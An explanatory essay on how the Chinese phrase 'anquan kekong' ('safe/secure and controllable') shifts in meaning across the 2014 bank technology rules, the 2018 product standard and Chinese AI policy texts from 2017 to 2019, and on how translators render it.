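# Anquan and "safe and controllable" in the language of Chinese AI companies

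## One word for safety and security, and the phrases built on it

*Anquan* (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both safety and security. *Anquan kekong* (安全可控) adds the word for "controllable", and Chinese officials and technology companies have used the phrase as a slogan for more than a decade. Translators render the same four characters as "secure and controllable" when the subject is computer networks and "safe and controllable" when it is artificial intelligence. Foreign technology companies encountered the slogan in 2014, when Chinese regulators put it into purchasing rules for banks. It was then adopted in national AI policy, and the heads of Chinese AI companies now use it too.

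An English reader who sees an executive promise "safe and controllable AI" will probably think of AI that might escape human control. The executive may have meant that, but may equally have meant that the company's chatbot will not produce banned political material, or that no foreign government can cut off the company's supply of chips. The English wording rarely shows which meaning was intended, because the translator has already chosen "safe" or "secure" for *anquan*.

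### Anquan and its compounds

Engineers who write in English distinguish safety from security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a paper for Chinese computer scientists, borrows a rule of thumb that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. A car has a safety problem if its perception system misjudges the road because it is not good enough, and a security problem if an attacker poisons the system's training data.

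Safety and security affect each other, which is why Zhao thinks using a single word for both is harmful. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its car has a remedy for every hazard the engineers have identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives obstacles. This security breach also invalidates the safety argument. If everything is called an *anquan* problem (安全问题) in the review documents, the reviewers may check the list of hazards and never ask who might want to break in.

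In most Chinese sentences, a second word makes clear which meaning of *anquan* is intended. *Wangluo anquan* (网络安全, "network anquan") is cybersecurity, and *shuju anquan* (数据安全) is data security; each term appears in the title of a national law. *Guojia anquan* (国家安全) is national security, which in official use covers the political system as well as the armed forces. *Anquan shengchan* (安全生产), literally "safe production", refers to preventing accidents such as mine explosions and factory fires. *Neirong anquan* (内容安全), content security, means keeping prohibited material, above all politically sensitive material, out of what a service publishes or generates. An English speaker might call this moderation or censorship.

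The meanings of these compounds are less tidy than a list suggests. In 2018 CAICT, a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a white paper on AI and *anquan*, excerpted in English as DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019). The white paper puts biased training data under data security and mass unemployment under "societal security". The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is the national standard for chatbots and other generative services, and despite its title, much of it concerns what a model may generate.

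When *anquan* is paired only with "artificial intelligence", as in *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), the pairing doesn't show whether it means safety or security. The phrase is not rare. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which maps the vocabulary of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, found that *anquan* was linked to more of the other leading terms in the Chinese texts than any other word. "Artificial intelligence" had fewer links, although it appears 371 times and *anquan* 196 times. The paper's table translates *anquan* only as "safety".

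Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using a separate word for security, *anbao* (安保), which Chinese already uses for work such as guarding embassies. He would leave the names of laws and standards unchanged and start with new papers and textbooks. He concedes that the strongest objection is habit, since statutes, standards and academic disciplines already use the old names. For now, readers of Chinese company statements cannot rely on *anbao* to tell security from safety.

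### Controllable by whom

*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable" and, like the English adjective, doesn't specify who does the controlling. A speaker can add that in a full sentence but has no room for it in a four-character slogan. Chinese officials often describe debt risk as *kekong*, meaning that the authorities can keep the damage within bounds. CAICT applies the same reasoning to AI when it calls for keeping the effects on industry and society within a "controllable range".

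The vagueness is convenient because it lets a speaker satisfy several audiences at once. A company head might promise *anquan kekong* AI to a room that holds a minister, an internet regulator, a bank that buys his software and some of his own engineers. The minister hears that China will not depend on American chips, the regulator hears that the chatbot's answers will be acceptable, and the bank hears that its data will not leak. The engineers may hear something about an off switch. None of them has heard a promise they could later check. It is hard to prove that speakers choose the phrase for this reason, but they benefit from its vagueness whether or not they do.

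*Zizhu kekong* (自主可控) is much narrower. *Zizhu* means acting on one's own account, and the full phrase describes technology that China can make and run without foreign suppliers. The usual English translation, "autonomous and controllable", can mislead in writing about AI, where "autonomous" normally describes the machine. Chinese has the same ambiguity. A bilingual glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) quotes an official warning that a future AI might acquire outside resources on its own (自主获取外部资源). The warning uses *zizhu* for the machine's autonomy, which is a danger, rather than for China's autonomy, which is the slogan's goal.

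The opposite of *kekong* is *shikong* (失控), "out of control", an everyday word used for things like a skidding car or runaway prices. Neither word indicates who does the controlling.

### Five things "controllable" can mean

With "artificial intelligence" as its object, *kekong* has at least five readings.

Independence from foreign suppliers is the oldest of these meanings in policy. CAICT's white paper called for the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms to solve the "stranglehold" problem at the foundations of the industry. In this sense, technology is controllable if it keeps working when a foreign seller stops selling. The white paper also recommended importing foreign technology, absorbing it and building on it, so "controllable" did not have to mean total self-sufficiency.

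The 2025 standard for generative services covers three more meanings of *anquan*. The first is protection from attackers, for which companies must inspect their models for backdoors and audit their code for vulnerabilities. The second is state control of content, although the state only decides what companies must filter and the companies do the filtering. They must test what their models produce against a list of 31 risks, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that violations of "core socialist values" (社会主义核心价值观) are at the top of that list. The third is a firm's control of its own product, which the standard addresses in clauses on reducing errors and making answers more useful.

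The remaining meaning is human control of a system that might escape. In September 2025, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued the second version of a framework on AI risks. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI content. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework's principle that humans should keep the final decision and its proposals for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations.

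A speaker can sincerely mean two of these at once. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's control, so the party has its own reason to worry. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, seems to combine these meanings. According to China Daily (2025), he said the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, and he named national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity together as the things to protect.

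Still, each reading would require a company to do something different to keep its promise: buy Chinese chips, close security holes, filter answers, test its product properly, or build a shutdown mechanism that works on a system trying to avoid shutdown. Success at any one of these gives very little assurance about the others, since a perfectly censored model could run on smuggled American chips.

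### What it is to lose control

"Loss of control" has a fairly settled core meaning in international writing on AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives two definitions. In the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, it means that general-purpose systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a lower threshold, which is met when people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

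The first definition is better for interpreting what Chinese executives say, because it includes the word "anyone's". If a thief steals a model and runs it, its maker has lost control of it, but the thief has gained control. If an American supplier cuts off a Chinese customer, the customer has lost something important, but the supplier is still in charge. Neither case is loss of control under this definition, because someone still has control. The definition also doesn't specify how control is lost. Barrett and colleagues distinguish an active form, in which the system works to undermine human control, from a passive one, in which people stop supervising it.

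Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most writers on the subject never explain what control is before they discuss losing it. They define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. Control is therefore relative to a particular group and level, and one group may have control of a situation in which another has lost it. This definition is much broader than the usual one, and by their own account it makes loss of control an old and common event. It is too broad for sorting out what executives mean by an escaping AI, but asking who is in control is useful when reading "safe and controllable", because the slogan doesn't name a controller.

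Chinese *shikong* is looser than the English technical term "loss of control". The Tsinghua CISS glossary says it applies to AI when the system fails to run towards the goals people expected, or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Taken literally, the first condition would cover a delivery robot that turns down the wrong street. The glossary also quotes a passage from TC260's 2025 framework that applies the word to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (核生化导武器知识、能力失控). The concern there is that terrorists will use the model, which may do everything its users tell it to.

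*Shikong* in a Chinese text, or "loss of control" in its translation, does not necessarily refer to an AI escaping human control; the meaning depends on the context. The framework has a clearer expression for such an escape, *tuoli renlei kongzhi* (脱离人类控制), "breaking away from human control". It appears in a scenario in which an AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for power.

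### The three questions

When interpreting the slogan "safe and controllable", it helps to ask who controls, what is controlled, and against what danger. The phrase 安全可控的人工智能 (*anquan kekong de rengong zhineng*, "anquan and controllable artificial intelligence"), for example, leaves all three open. Below are five translations of it, each with the kind of neighbouring words that would favour that reading.

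| Reading | Who controls what, and against what danger | A translation that commits itself | Words nearby that point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from suppliers | China or its firms control the supply of chips and software, against a foreign cut-off | "secure AI that China can build and run by itself" | 自主 (autonomous), 芯片 (chips), 卡脖子 ("stranglehold") |
| Protection from attackers | The operator controls access to the model and its data, against intruders | "AI secure against attack" | 漏洞 (vulnerabilities), 后门 (backdoors), 攻击 (attack) |
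| State control of content | The state, through the company, controls what the model produces, against prohibited material | "AI whose output stays within the rules" | 内容 (content), 违法不良信息 (illegal and unhealthy information) |
| A firm's control of its product | The maker controls how its product behaves, against errors and accidents | "dependable AI that does what its maker intends" | 准确 (accurate), 产品 (product), 用户 (users) |
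| Human control | People control a system that might act against them, against its escape | "safe AI that stays under human control" | 脱离人类控制 (breaking away from human control), 熔断 (circuit breaker) |

The surrounding paragraph is a better guide to the meaning of *anquan* than the adjacent adjective. Chinese leaders have for years called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控). Because "reliable" sounds like an engineering term, a reader might take the phrase to be about the firm's control of its product. But Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, concluded from the wider context that the leaders were mostly thinking of national security and sovereign control over the technology.

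He applied the same method to a sentence from the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of its leadership in July 2024, which called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The sentence comes in a passage on public safety, after food and drugs, the control of biological hazards and cybersecurity, while the plenum document deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan inferred that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, not censorship. That seems right as far as it goes, but the sentence's position only narrows the possible meanings. An official explainer later mentioned jobs and privacy, and an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, mentioned the risks of large models.

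It also matters which noun the adjective describes. When the CAC announced the 2025 framework, it hoped for a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI development ecosystem, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* puts it in English. Here "controllable" describes a whole industry, which leaves open whether a particular model can be switched off.

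### What translators do

Translators render *anquan* differently, and the same institution may change its translation from one year to the next. CAICT's white paper became "AI Security" in English, although it covers unemployment and ethics. The translation also uses "safe" a few lines into the definition, where it calls for the "safe and steady development of AI". A 2018 standard grades computers and office software by how *anquan kekong* they are. Its official English title, *Controllability evaluation index for security of information technology products*, makes controllability a means to security, whereas the Chinese puts the two words side by side as a single quality.

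TC260, the most instructive case, has "cybersecurity" in its name but chose "safety" for the English text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). For the 2025 standard on generative services, which TC260 also administers, the Chinese drafters used "security" in their English title. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used "safety" in its translation instead, as it had for the 2024 technical document behind the standard. CSET explained in a note that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse.

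The note is useful, but its reasoning is only partly convincing. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about Taiwan has not had an accident in the usual engineering sense, and for many of the rules "content security" would be a more accurate translation. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) cites the 2024 document as "AI Security Requirements", so a reader who sees both this title and CSET's version could mistake them for two documents.

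Other writers translate *anquan* with both words. Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes "safety/security" wherever the sense is unclear, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, does the same when translating titles. The combined form is ugly but probably the best available practice. Even so, Sheehan and Singer went back to plain "safety" a year later, because the English version of the framework they were discussing used that word. The joint pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 had only *anquan* in its Chinese title, while its English text used the phrase "AI safety and security".

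When a Chinese executive's words are translated into English, the choice between "safe" and "secure" is the translator's, since *anquan* can mean either. The surrounding Chinese sentences are the evidence for which one the speaker meant.

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, putting national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its work. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that a focus on harms with a clear perpetrator would neglect systems that go wrong by themselves, and compared it to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the condition of the aeroplane. The new English name signalled the change of mission, but in Chinese both names translate as 人工智能安全研究所 unless the writer uses a term like Zhao's *anbao*.

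## The bank technology rules of 2014 and what "secure and controllable" required

The slogan became known abroad because of a purchasing target for banks. On 3 September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC), which then supervised the country's banks, issued Opinion No. 39 jointly with three other government departments. The opinion called for about 75 percent of the information technology in Chinese banks to be *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "secure and controllable", by 2019. Guidelines No. 317, which the CBRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued on 26 December, set out which products would count.

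The phrase "secure and controllable" was in official use before the CBRC adopted it. Morrison & Foerster's *International IT Companies Face Continuing Headwinds In China* (2015), a law firm's alert to its clients, finds it in the industry ministry's plan for the information-security industry from 2011 to 2015. The ministry listed finance, energy, transport and e-government among the sectors that should use more "secure and controllable" products. It used the phrase again in an opinion on telecoms and the internet, a few days before the bank rules came out.

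### The definition and the quotas

KPMG's *网络安全变革及对中国银行业的影响* (2015), a guide for banks whose title means roughly "The shift in cybersecurity and its effect on Chinese banking", gives the Chinese wording of the definition. The technology must "meet the information security needs of banking" (满足银行业信息安全需求), and three kinds of risk must be *kekong* (controllable). Here the slogan's *anquan* refers to the bank's need for information security, and its *kekong* describes risks, much as it does when officials call debt risk controllable.

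The first kind is technical risk. A bank must be able to find, monitor and control the risks in the systems it uses, and the seller must give it the knowledge and tools to do so. Outsourcing risk is the danger that a bank will lose its own expertise, its service will stop or its data will leak when outsiders run its systems. Supply chain risk is the danger that a system will fail because a closed supply channel or an intellectual property restriction has made repairs, support or upgrades unavailable. None of these definitions mentions a country, and a Chinese supplier that went bankrupt could do a bank the same harm as an American one that obeyed an export ban.

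From 2015, each bank had to increase its use of "secure and controllable" technology by at least 15 percent a year until the share reached at least 75 percent in 2019. The 15 percent must mean percentage points, because five yearly increases of 15 points make 75. A bank that started at 15 percent and raised that share by 15 percent a year would have reached only about 26 percent by 2019. Morrison & Foerster likewise give the goals as 15 percent in 2015 and no less than 75 percent in 2019.

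Banks also had to spend at least 5 percent of their yearly technology budget on research into "secure and controllable" systems. By 15 March 2015, less than three months after the guidelines appeared, they had to send the regulator a plan and name the team in charge of it. The rules covered every bank set up in China. King & Wood Mallesons' *China Banking IT regulation tightened up* (2015) says this probably included foreign-owned banks, both separate legal entities and branches, although the regulator seemed to be targeting the separate entities first.

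### How a product qualified

To tell whether it could buy a particular router, a bank needed both the definition and the catalogue attached to No. 317. The catalogue divided bank technology into 68 kinds of product and service and set separate conditions for each. Morrison & Foerster count about 50 kinds of hardware (such as mainframes, cash machines and printers), 12 kinds of software and 6 kinds of technical service.

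The requirement to file source code, the human-readable text of a program, alarmed foreign companies most. Sellers had to file it with the CBRC for every kind of software in the catalogue and for the built-in software of many kinds of hardware. The security argument for this requirement is that a reviewer can search the code for hidden backdoors. But anyone who obtains the code can also copy it or look for flaws to exploit. Many sellers had already refused to give Chinese authorities their code under a voluntary copyright registration scheme, even though registering would have given them better legal protection.

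The built-in software in almost all networking, storage and security equipment also had to be under "indigenous" intellectual property rights. Under a note to the catalogue, a Chinese party had to either own and control the rights exclusively or hold long-term rights of use with no restrictions on innovation. Trusted computing modules, which help a computer check whether anyone has tampered with it, needed a Chinese encryption certificate. Modules built to the international standard did not have one, so in effect only those built to the Chinese standard qualified. Nearly all suppliers had to run research and service centres in China and show that supply chain risk was "controllable". Some commentators took the supply chain condition to mean manufacture in China, though Morrison & Foerster thought this reading might be too cautious.

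A foreign company selling routers to a bank would probably have had to file the source code of the router's built-in software, transfer or license the rights to a Chinese party on generous terms, open a research centre in China if it had none, and satisfy an evaluator about its supply chain. A Chinese competitor would have faced the same requirements, including filing its code, but it could have met the conditions on ownership and location without changing its business.

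The catalogue also set minimum shares for 2015. These were 100 percent for most computer hardware and all security equipment, but only 5, 10 or 15 percent for specialised banking software, depending on the type of bank. These targets applied mainly to new equipment. For mainframes, operating systems and databases, where Chinese substitutes were weakest, KPMG describe the banks' task in 2015 as mostly research and trial.

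### Objections, defence and suspension

Foreign trade associations wrote to the Communist Party's leading group on cyberspace in January 2015, and to members of the American cabinet in February. The Office of the United States Trade Representative took up the complaint in its yearly review of telecommunications trade. The office questioned whether the rules were compatible with four World Trade Organization agreements, on technical barriers, goods, services and investment measures, according to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China’s Banking Opinions and Draft Counterterrorism* (2015). President Obama also raised the guidelines with Xi Jinping, according to a commentary on No. 317 by Chen, Han and Zhang, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons.

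The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Preventing Deglobalization* (2016) reports that CBRC officials acknowledged informally that they understood "secure and controllable" products to be ones made in China, with source code stored and research carried out there. The Chamber is a business lobby that was a party to the dispute, and it doesn't name the officials. But the catalogue did require local research centres and the filing of source code, so only local manufacture clearly goes beyond the written conditions.

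The CBRC publicly defended the rules by saying that it had no objection to foreign products as such. In an explanatory notice of 12 February 2015, it said that a product's country of origin was not a necessary consideration, and it relaxed two of the most disputed conditions. The details of source code filing were still under study, and the CBRC would hear various opinions before enforcing anything. For software supplied with equipment, proof of lawful origin or of intellectual property rights would be enough. KPMG concluded that a foreign seller could still qualify if it opened up its core technology and cooperated with Chinese partners.

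Yet the same guide describes No. 39 as a policy for getting domestic technology into the banks (促进国产信息技术落地银行业), and lists making important systems *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), or controllable without foreign suppliers, as one of its goals. The Chinese lawyers Chen, Han and Zhang reported that some people equated independent control with localisation. Others in the industry believed that a foreign manufacturer could meet the requirement by sharing its intellectual property in a joint venture or by opening a technical centre in China. The three lawyers thought No. 317 had not settled the criteria.

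The CBRC and the industry ministry suspended No. 317, according to *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, an account by the United States Information Technology Office (USITO), a trade association in Beijing. Zhao Zeliang, who headed the CAC's network security department, told USITO and a few other foreign associations about the suspension on 16 April. He said that parts of No. 317 did not fit China's national principles and positions and needed revision, but that the government would still require the CBRC to improve the security of bank technology.

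The official notice to the banks was dated 13 April. Thirty-one trade associations sent another protest letter the same day, too late to have influenced it. In its account, USITO mentions only No. 317, the document with the catalogue, and does not say what happened to the 75 percent target in No. 39. At the two governments' annual dialogue in June, China promised to withdraw the guidelines and invite public comment on a new draft.

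The insurance regulator then drafted similar rules in October 2015, which would have required "secure and controllable" technology throughout the industry. The April 2016 version dropped all references to indigenous intellectual property but kept the demands for domestic certification and for storing data in China.

### A central bank official and a president

In January 2016 Wang Yonghong, head of the science and technology department at the People's Bank of China, the central bank, published an article in favour of resuming the campaign. According to USITO's *PBoC Official Advocates for Resuming "Secure & Controllable" Requirements in Financial Sector*, he explicitly connected "secure and controllable" with local products. He proposed that banks temporarily tolerate lower quality and security defects to give Chinese industry time to develop.

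Wang also listed products that were ready for replacement, including network equipment, firewalls, antivirus software and PC servers. He wanted procurement catalogues and fixed ratios like those in the suspended guidelines. He argued that American products were full of backdoors because of CALEA, a 1994 law that requires telephone companies to build networks the police can tap. This is a poor argument about antivirus software, which the law doesn't cover. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed how American intelligence agencies exploited American technology, would have supported his case better.

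Wang's proposal to accept security defects in the name of *anquan* makes some sense, though it looks absurd, if the danger is a supplier who answers to a foreign government. A bank can patch an ordinary flaw in a Chinese firewall, and may prefer that flaw to a backdoor it will never find, or to a product whose maker can stop supporting it on orders from Washington. The proposal is strong evidence against reading "secure and controllable" as a simple promise of well-made, secure products, but it doesn't show that Wang cared only about sales.

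Xi Jinping used the phrase differently three months later, in a speech on cybersecurity on 19 April 2016 that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites at length. He asked officials to distinguish between technologies that could be imported but had to be *anquan kekong* (可以引进但必须安全可控), those that could be imported and built upon, those that could be developed jointly with others, and those that China had to develop entirely by itself. If a technology can be imported and still be *anquan kekong*, the phrase cannot simply mean "Chinese-made". Xi's usage supported the CBRC's public defence better than the central bank official's did.

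### Which law uses which phrase

The National Security Law of 1 July 2015 uses both phrases in neighbouring articles. Article 24, on innovation, calls for strategic and core technologies that are *zizhu kekong* (自主可控). Article 25, on networks, calls for core network technology, critical infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important sectors to be *anquan kekong* (安全可控). The drafters evidently did not treat the phrases as interchangeable, although English summaries can easily blur the difference.

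Neither article includes a test that a product could pass or fail, since Chinese laws of this kind usually leave such details to later regulations. Article 25 also covers network attacks, intrusions, the theft of secrets and the spread of "illegal and harmful information" (违法有害信息). The same article therefore covered both protection from attackers and control of content eight years before China regulated chatbots.

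The Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature passed on 7 November 2016 and amended in 2025 to cover AI, instead promotes network products and services that are *anquan kexin* (安全可信), "secure and trustworthy" (Article 16). The second draft, published in July 2016, already had this milder wording, but it did not reassure foreign businesses. In August about 40 trade associations wrote to Li Keqiang, then premier. Under the draft, operators of critical information infrastructure could buy a product that might affect national security only after a security review, and the Chamber expected the technical standards behind the law to favour Chinese products.

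*Anquan kekong* itself soon came back in one of those standards.

### The 2018 standard

GB/T 36630 is a national standard in five parts: general principles, processors, operating systems, office software and general-purpose computers. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, prepared the standard, which came out on 17 September 2018 and took effect on 1 April 2019. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, not compulsory. *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains why a seller may have to comply anyway. Government bodies and state-owned companies can put a recommended standard into their purchasing terms, other customers may refuse to buy without a certificate, and regulators may audit a company against it.

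The general principles in the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018) give the fullest official account of what *anquan kekong* means for a product. They are meant to protect three rights of the user. The right to control data bars the supplier from taking the user's data without authorisation. The right to control the product bars the supplier from operating it over the network without permission. The right to choose products bars the supplier from exploiting the user's dependence, for example by withholding reasonable support, forcing updates or maliciously cutting off supply.

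In each case the standard protects the user's control from the supplier. A Chinese supplier that secretly collected its customers' data would fail the standard just as an American one would. The standard also covers the state's interests, since its list of risks ends with a general clause on anything else that may endanger national security or the public interest.

An evaluation starts with any "priority" items that the standard sets for that type of product. A product that fails one of these scores zero, and the evaluation ends. Otherwise, it earns points under three headings that follow its life cycle. The first is research and production. The second is the supply chain, which covers whether the supplier can keep delivering, whether its core components are themselves *anquan kekong*, and whether it can trace each link. The third is maintenance, which includes how quickly and reliably the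 supplier provides service and what it does with the user's data.

The Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.2-2018* (2018) makes intellectual property the priority item for processors. A supplier must lawfully own the rights in its chip or lawfully use them, and a court judgment for infringement that it has not properly dealt with reduces the score to zero. This is a real concession compared with 2014, when the bank catalogue demanded that a Chinese party own the rights or hold them on long-term, unrestricted terms. An American company with its patents in order could pass the 2018 test. TC260 also reportedly deleted a source code requirement from the processor standard late in drafting, but CSIS warns that evaluators may still expect to see the code before they award a high score.

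The processor standard assesses how far a chip is *anquan kekong* but explicitly excludes the chip's security functions and security performance, which other standards cover. A processor with serious vulnerabilities could therefore score highly if its maker were lawful, stable and attentive to its customers. "Secure and controllable" is a misleading translation here, because the score measures how far the user can depend on the supplier.

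The standard's introduction also names the healthy and rapid development of the processor industry among its aims. Loongson, Zhaoxin and Phytium, Chinese chip designers whose products the standard would grade, helped draft it. Foreign companies could join some of TC260's working groups from 2016, and 16 had done so by the time CSIS wrote. Foreign participants told CSIS that the committee accepted their comments only when these posed no real obstacle to its plans.

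### Security need or market protection

There is a case for a real security need even without Wang's claims about backdoors. Chinese banks ran their core business on closed systems from a few foreign companies, and KPMG pointed out that faults in such systems were hard to fix quickly when nobody outside the company could see the code. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce concedes that governments have grounds to fear espionage and sabotage through the supply chain, but its main reply is that a product's security depends on how people make, use and maintain it, not on where they do so. This is right about flaws in the code, but location does affect the risk of a supply cut-off, because it helps determine which government can order a company to stop supplying the banks.

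There is also good evidence of protectionism. Rules from 2007 already allowed only companies with Chinese owners and Chinese intellectual property to sell security products for important systems, including those of banks. In 2009 the government began a campaign to replace imported high-end servers, and by 2013 the campaign had produced a Chinese model that state-owned banks adopted. The Chamber estimates that shutting out foreign technology more widely would cost China between 1.77 and 3.44 percent of GDP a year, though this doesn't show whether the fear behind such a policy was sincere.

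The quotas of 2015 are consistent with either protectionism or concern for security. They were highest where Chinese products could most easily replace foreign ones and lowest for specialised banking software, where a failure might do the most damage. That suggests protectionism, but a regulator who cared only about security would also have started with what it could replace, because a bank cannot swap its core software in a year without risking the breakdown it wants to prevent. The conditions in the catalogue are better evidence of the regulator's motives. Source code filing could help to find a backdoor. Chinese ownership of the rights makes it harder for a foreign company to withdraw a licence, though it does not improve the code. The demand for Chinese trusted computing modules is the hardest to defend on security grounds, because it ruled out an international standard without any test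 of whether the Chinese one was better.

On balance, the 2014 rules were a security policy that treated dependence on foreign suppliers as the main danger. Once the CBRC accepted that premise, the remedy was to help Chinese companies win customers, so nobody could tell the security motive from the commercial one by looking at the results.

The 2014 bank rules and the 2018 standard both name the buyer as the party in control. But under the suspended bank rules, the CBRC would have held the source code, set the quotas and judged the banks' progress, which would have given the state much of the control. Control was meant to cover equipment, software and data, as well as the supply of repairs and updates. The danger was that a supplier might spy, interfere or leave, and nobody in the dispute worried that the technology might act on its own. The 2018 standard protects users from suppliers who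 would limit their choice of products, but the 2014 rules would have limited banks' choice by making them fill three quarters of their inventory from an approved category.

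## How AI policy took over the phrase, 2017 to 2025

The bank rules and the 2018 standard applied *anquan kekong* (安全可控) to equipment and software that a customer might buy. From 2017 the Chinese leadership also applied it to artificial intelligence as a whole, without issuing a new definition. Readers have to infer the meaning from the surrounding sentences, which changed over eight years. Early texts mention the phrase alongside jobs, privacy, social stability and national security. An expert committee gave it a technical meaning in 2019, and human control of AI entered official language in 2021. Official texts mostly used other terms for independence from foreign suppliers, which had been the main concern of the bank rules.

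### Three sentences in the 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation AI Development Plan* on 8 July 2017, with the goal of making China a main world centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan contains the phrase "safe and controllable" twice and a longer version, which adds "reliable", once.

The longer version comes first, in an opening survey of China's position. The country must "ensure the *anquan*, reliable and controllable development of AI" (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展). According to the same paragraph, AI could change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, with far-reaching effects on government, economic security and social stability. These risks don't include AI escaping its operators' control or foreign suppliers stopping deliveries. "Controllable" describes development here,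 so the government wants to control how the technology spreads through society.

In the second passage, the drafters want China to lead in theory, hold the commanding heights in technology and be *anquan kekong* in application (应用上安全可控). They name no danger, and the slogan mainly completes a set of three parallel clauses.

Under the third passage, the government is to watch AI's effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, and to keep AI development "within an *anquan kekong* range" (确保把人工智能发展规制在安全可控范围内). The same section opens with national security and state secrets, and later calls for heavier penalties for data abuse and invasion of privacy. The verb is "regulate" (规制), so the state is plainly the controller, and *kekong* is used much as it is in official language about debt.

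The drafters did worry about foreign technology, and complained that China was far behind in high-end chips, core algorithms and basic software. But they put this complaint in a different paragraph and did not use *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), the term for independence from foreign suppliers. They used *zizhu* on its own, both for machines that operate autonomously, as in "autonomous unmanned systems" (自主无人系统), and for China's independence, as in the call for the country's own self-driving platform (我国自主的自动驾驶平台).

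The plan comes closest to mentioning an AI that escapes when it lists "robot alienation" (机器人异化) among the problems that countries should study together. The term suggests machines becoming foreign or hostile to people, but the drafters didn't explain it or connect it with the slogan. They were more specific about using AI for control. They expected it to detect changes in how groups think and feel, and called it irreplaceable for keeping society stable.

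### Xi's first AI session

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. At these sessions an expert lectures to the leaders, and the official report afterwards signals their priorities to lower officials. According to DigiChina's *Translation: Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi called for preventing AI's potential risks, safeguarding "the interests of the people and national security", and ensuring that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

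Xi kept the three adjectives from the 2017 plan but applied them to AI itself rather than to its development, and he added national security to the same sentence. The sentence comes late in a long paragraph about using AI in schools, hospitals, city management and policing, and leads into a call for research on legal, ethical and social issues. The report covers technological independence separately and much earlier, where Xi wanted China to have core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands".

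The lecturer was Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University. The official report gives his lecture a single line, so outsiders do not know which risks he described. In 2021 he and two colleagues published a paper on the ethical supervision of AI (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021) in a journal series on "*anquan* and *zizhu kekong*" (安全与自主可控) in new-generation AI. The series title joins the two terms with "and", as separate aims. That year Gao also co-wrote a much more alarming paper, which Sheehan describes, about an artificial general intelligence that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses people. Gao and his co-authors concluded that without sufficient countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Gao evidently took loss of control seriously by 2021, but that doesn't show that Xi meant loss of control in 2018, and in 2024 Gao was still describing general intelligence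 as a distant possibility.

### A technical definition in 2019

The office in charge of carrying out the 2017 plan set up an expert committee on AI governance. On 17 June 2019 the committee published eight principles and titled the fifth *anquan kekong*. Under this principle AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually become open to audit, supervision and tracing (可审核、可监督、可追溯). They should also become more robust and better at resisting interference.

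The definition is partly circular, since a principle called "controllable" requires controllability, but it is the nearest thing to a definition in the policy texts of these years. It covers the AI system rather than an industry or the pace of development, and an engineer could test some of the qualities it lists. The danger it addresses is a system that people cannot understand, that breaks easily, or that someone can disrupt from outside. The committee did not say who should control the system, though requiring it to be open to audit and supervision implies that someone outside it has the authority to inspect it.

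The committee also addressed more powerful AI, but under the eighth principle, "agile governance". There it called for continuing research into the risks of "more advanced AI in the future" (未来更高级人工智能), so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. If the committee had used *anquan kekong* to mean keeping control of such systems, this sentence would have belonged under the fifth principle.

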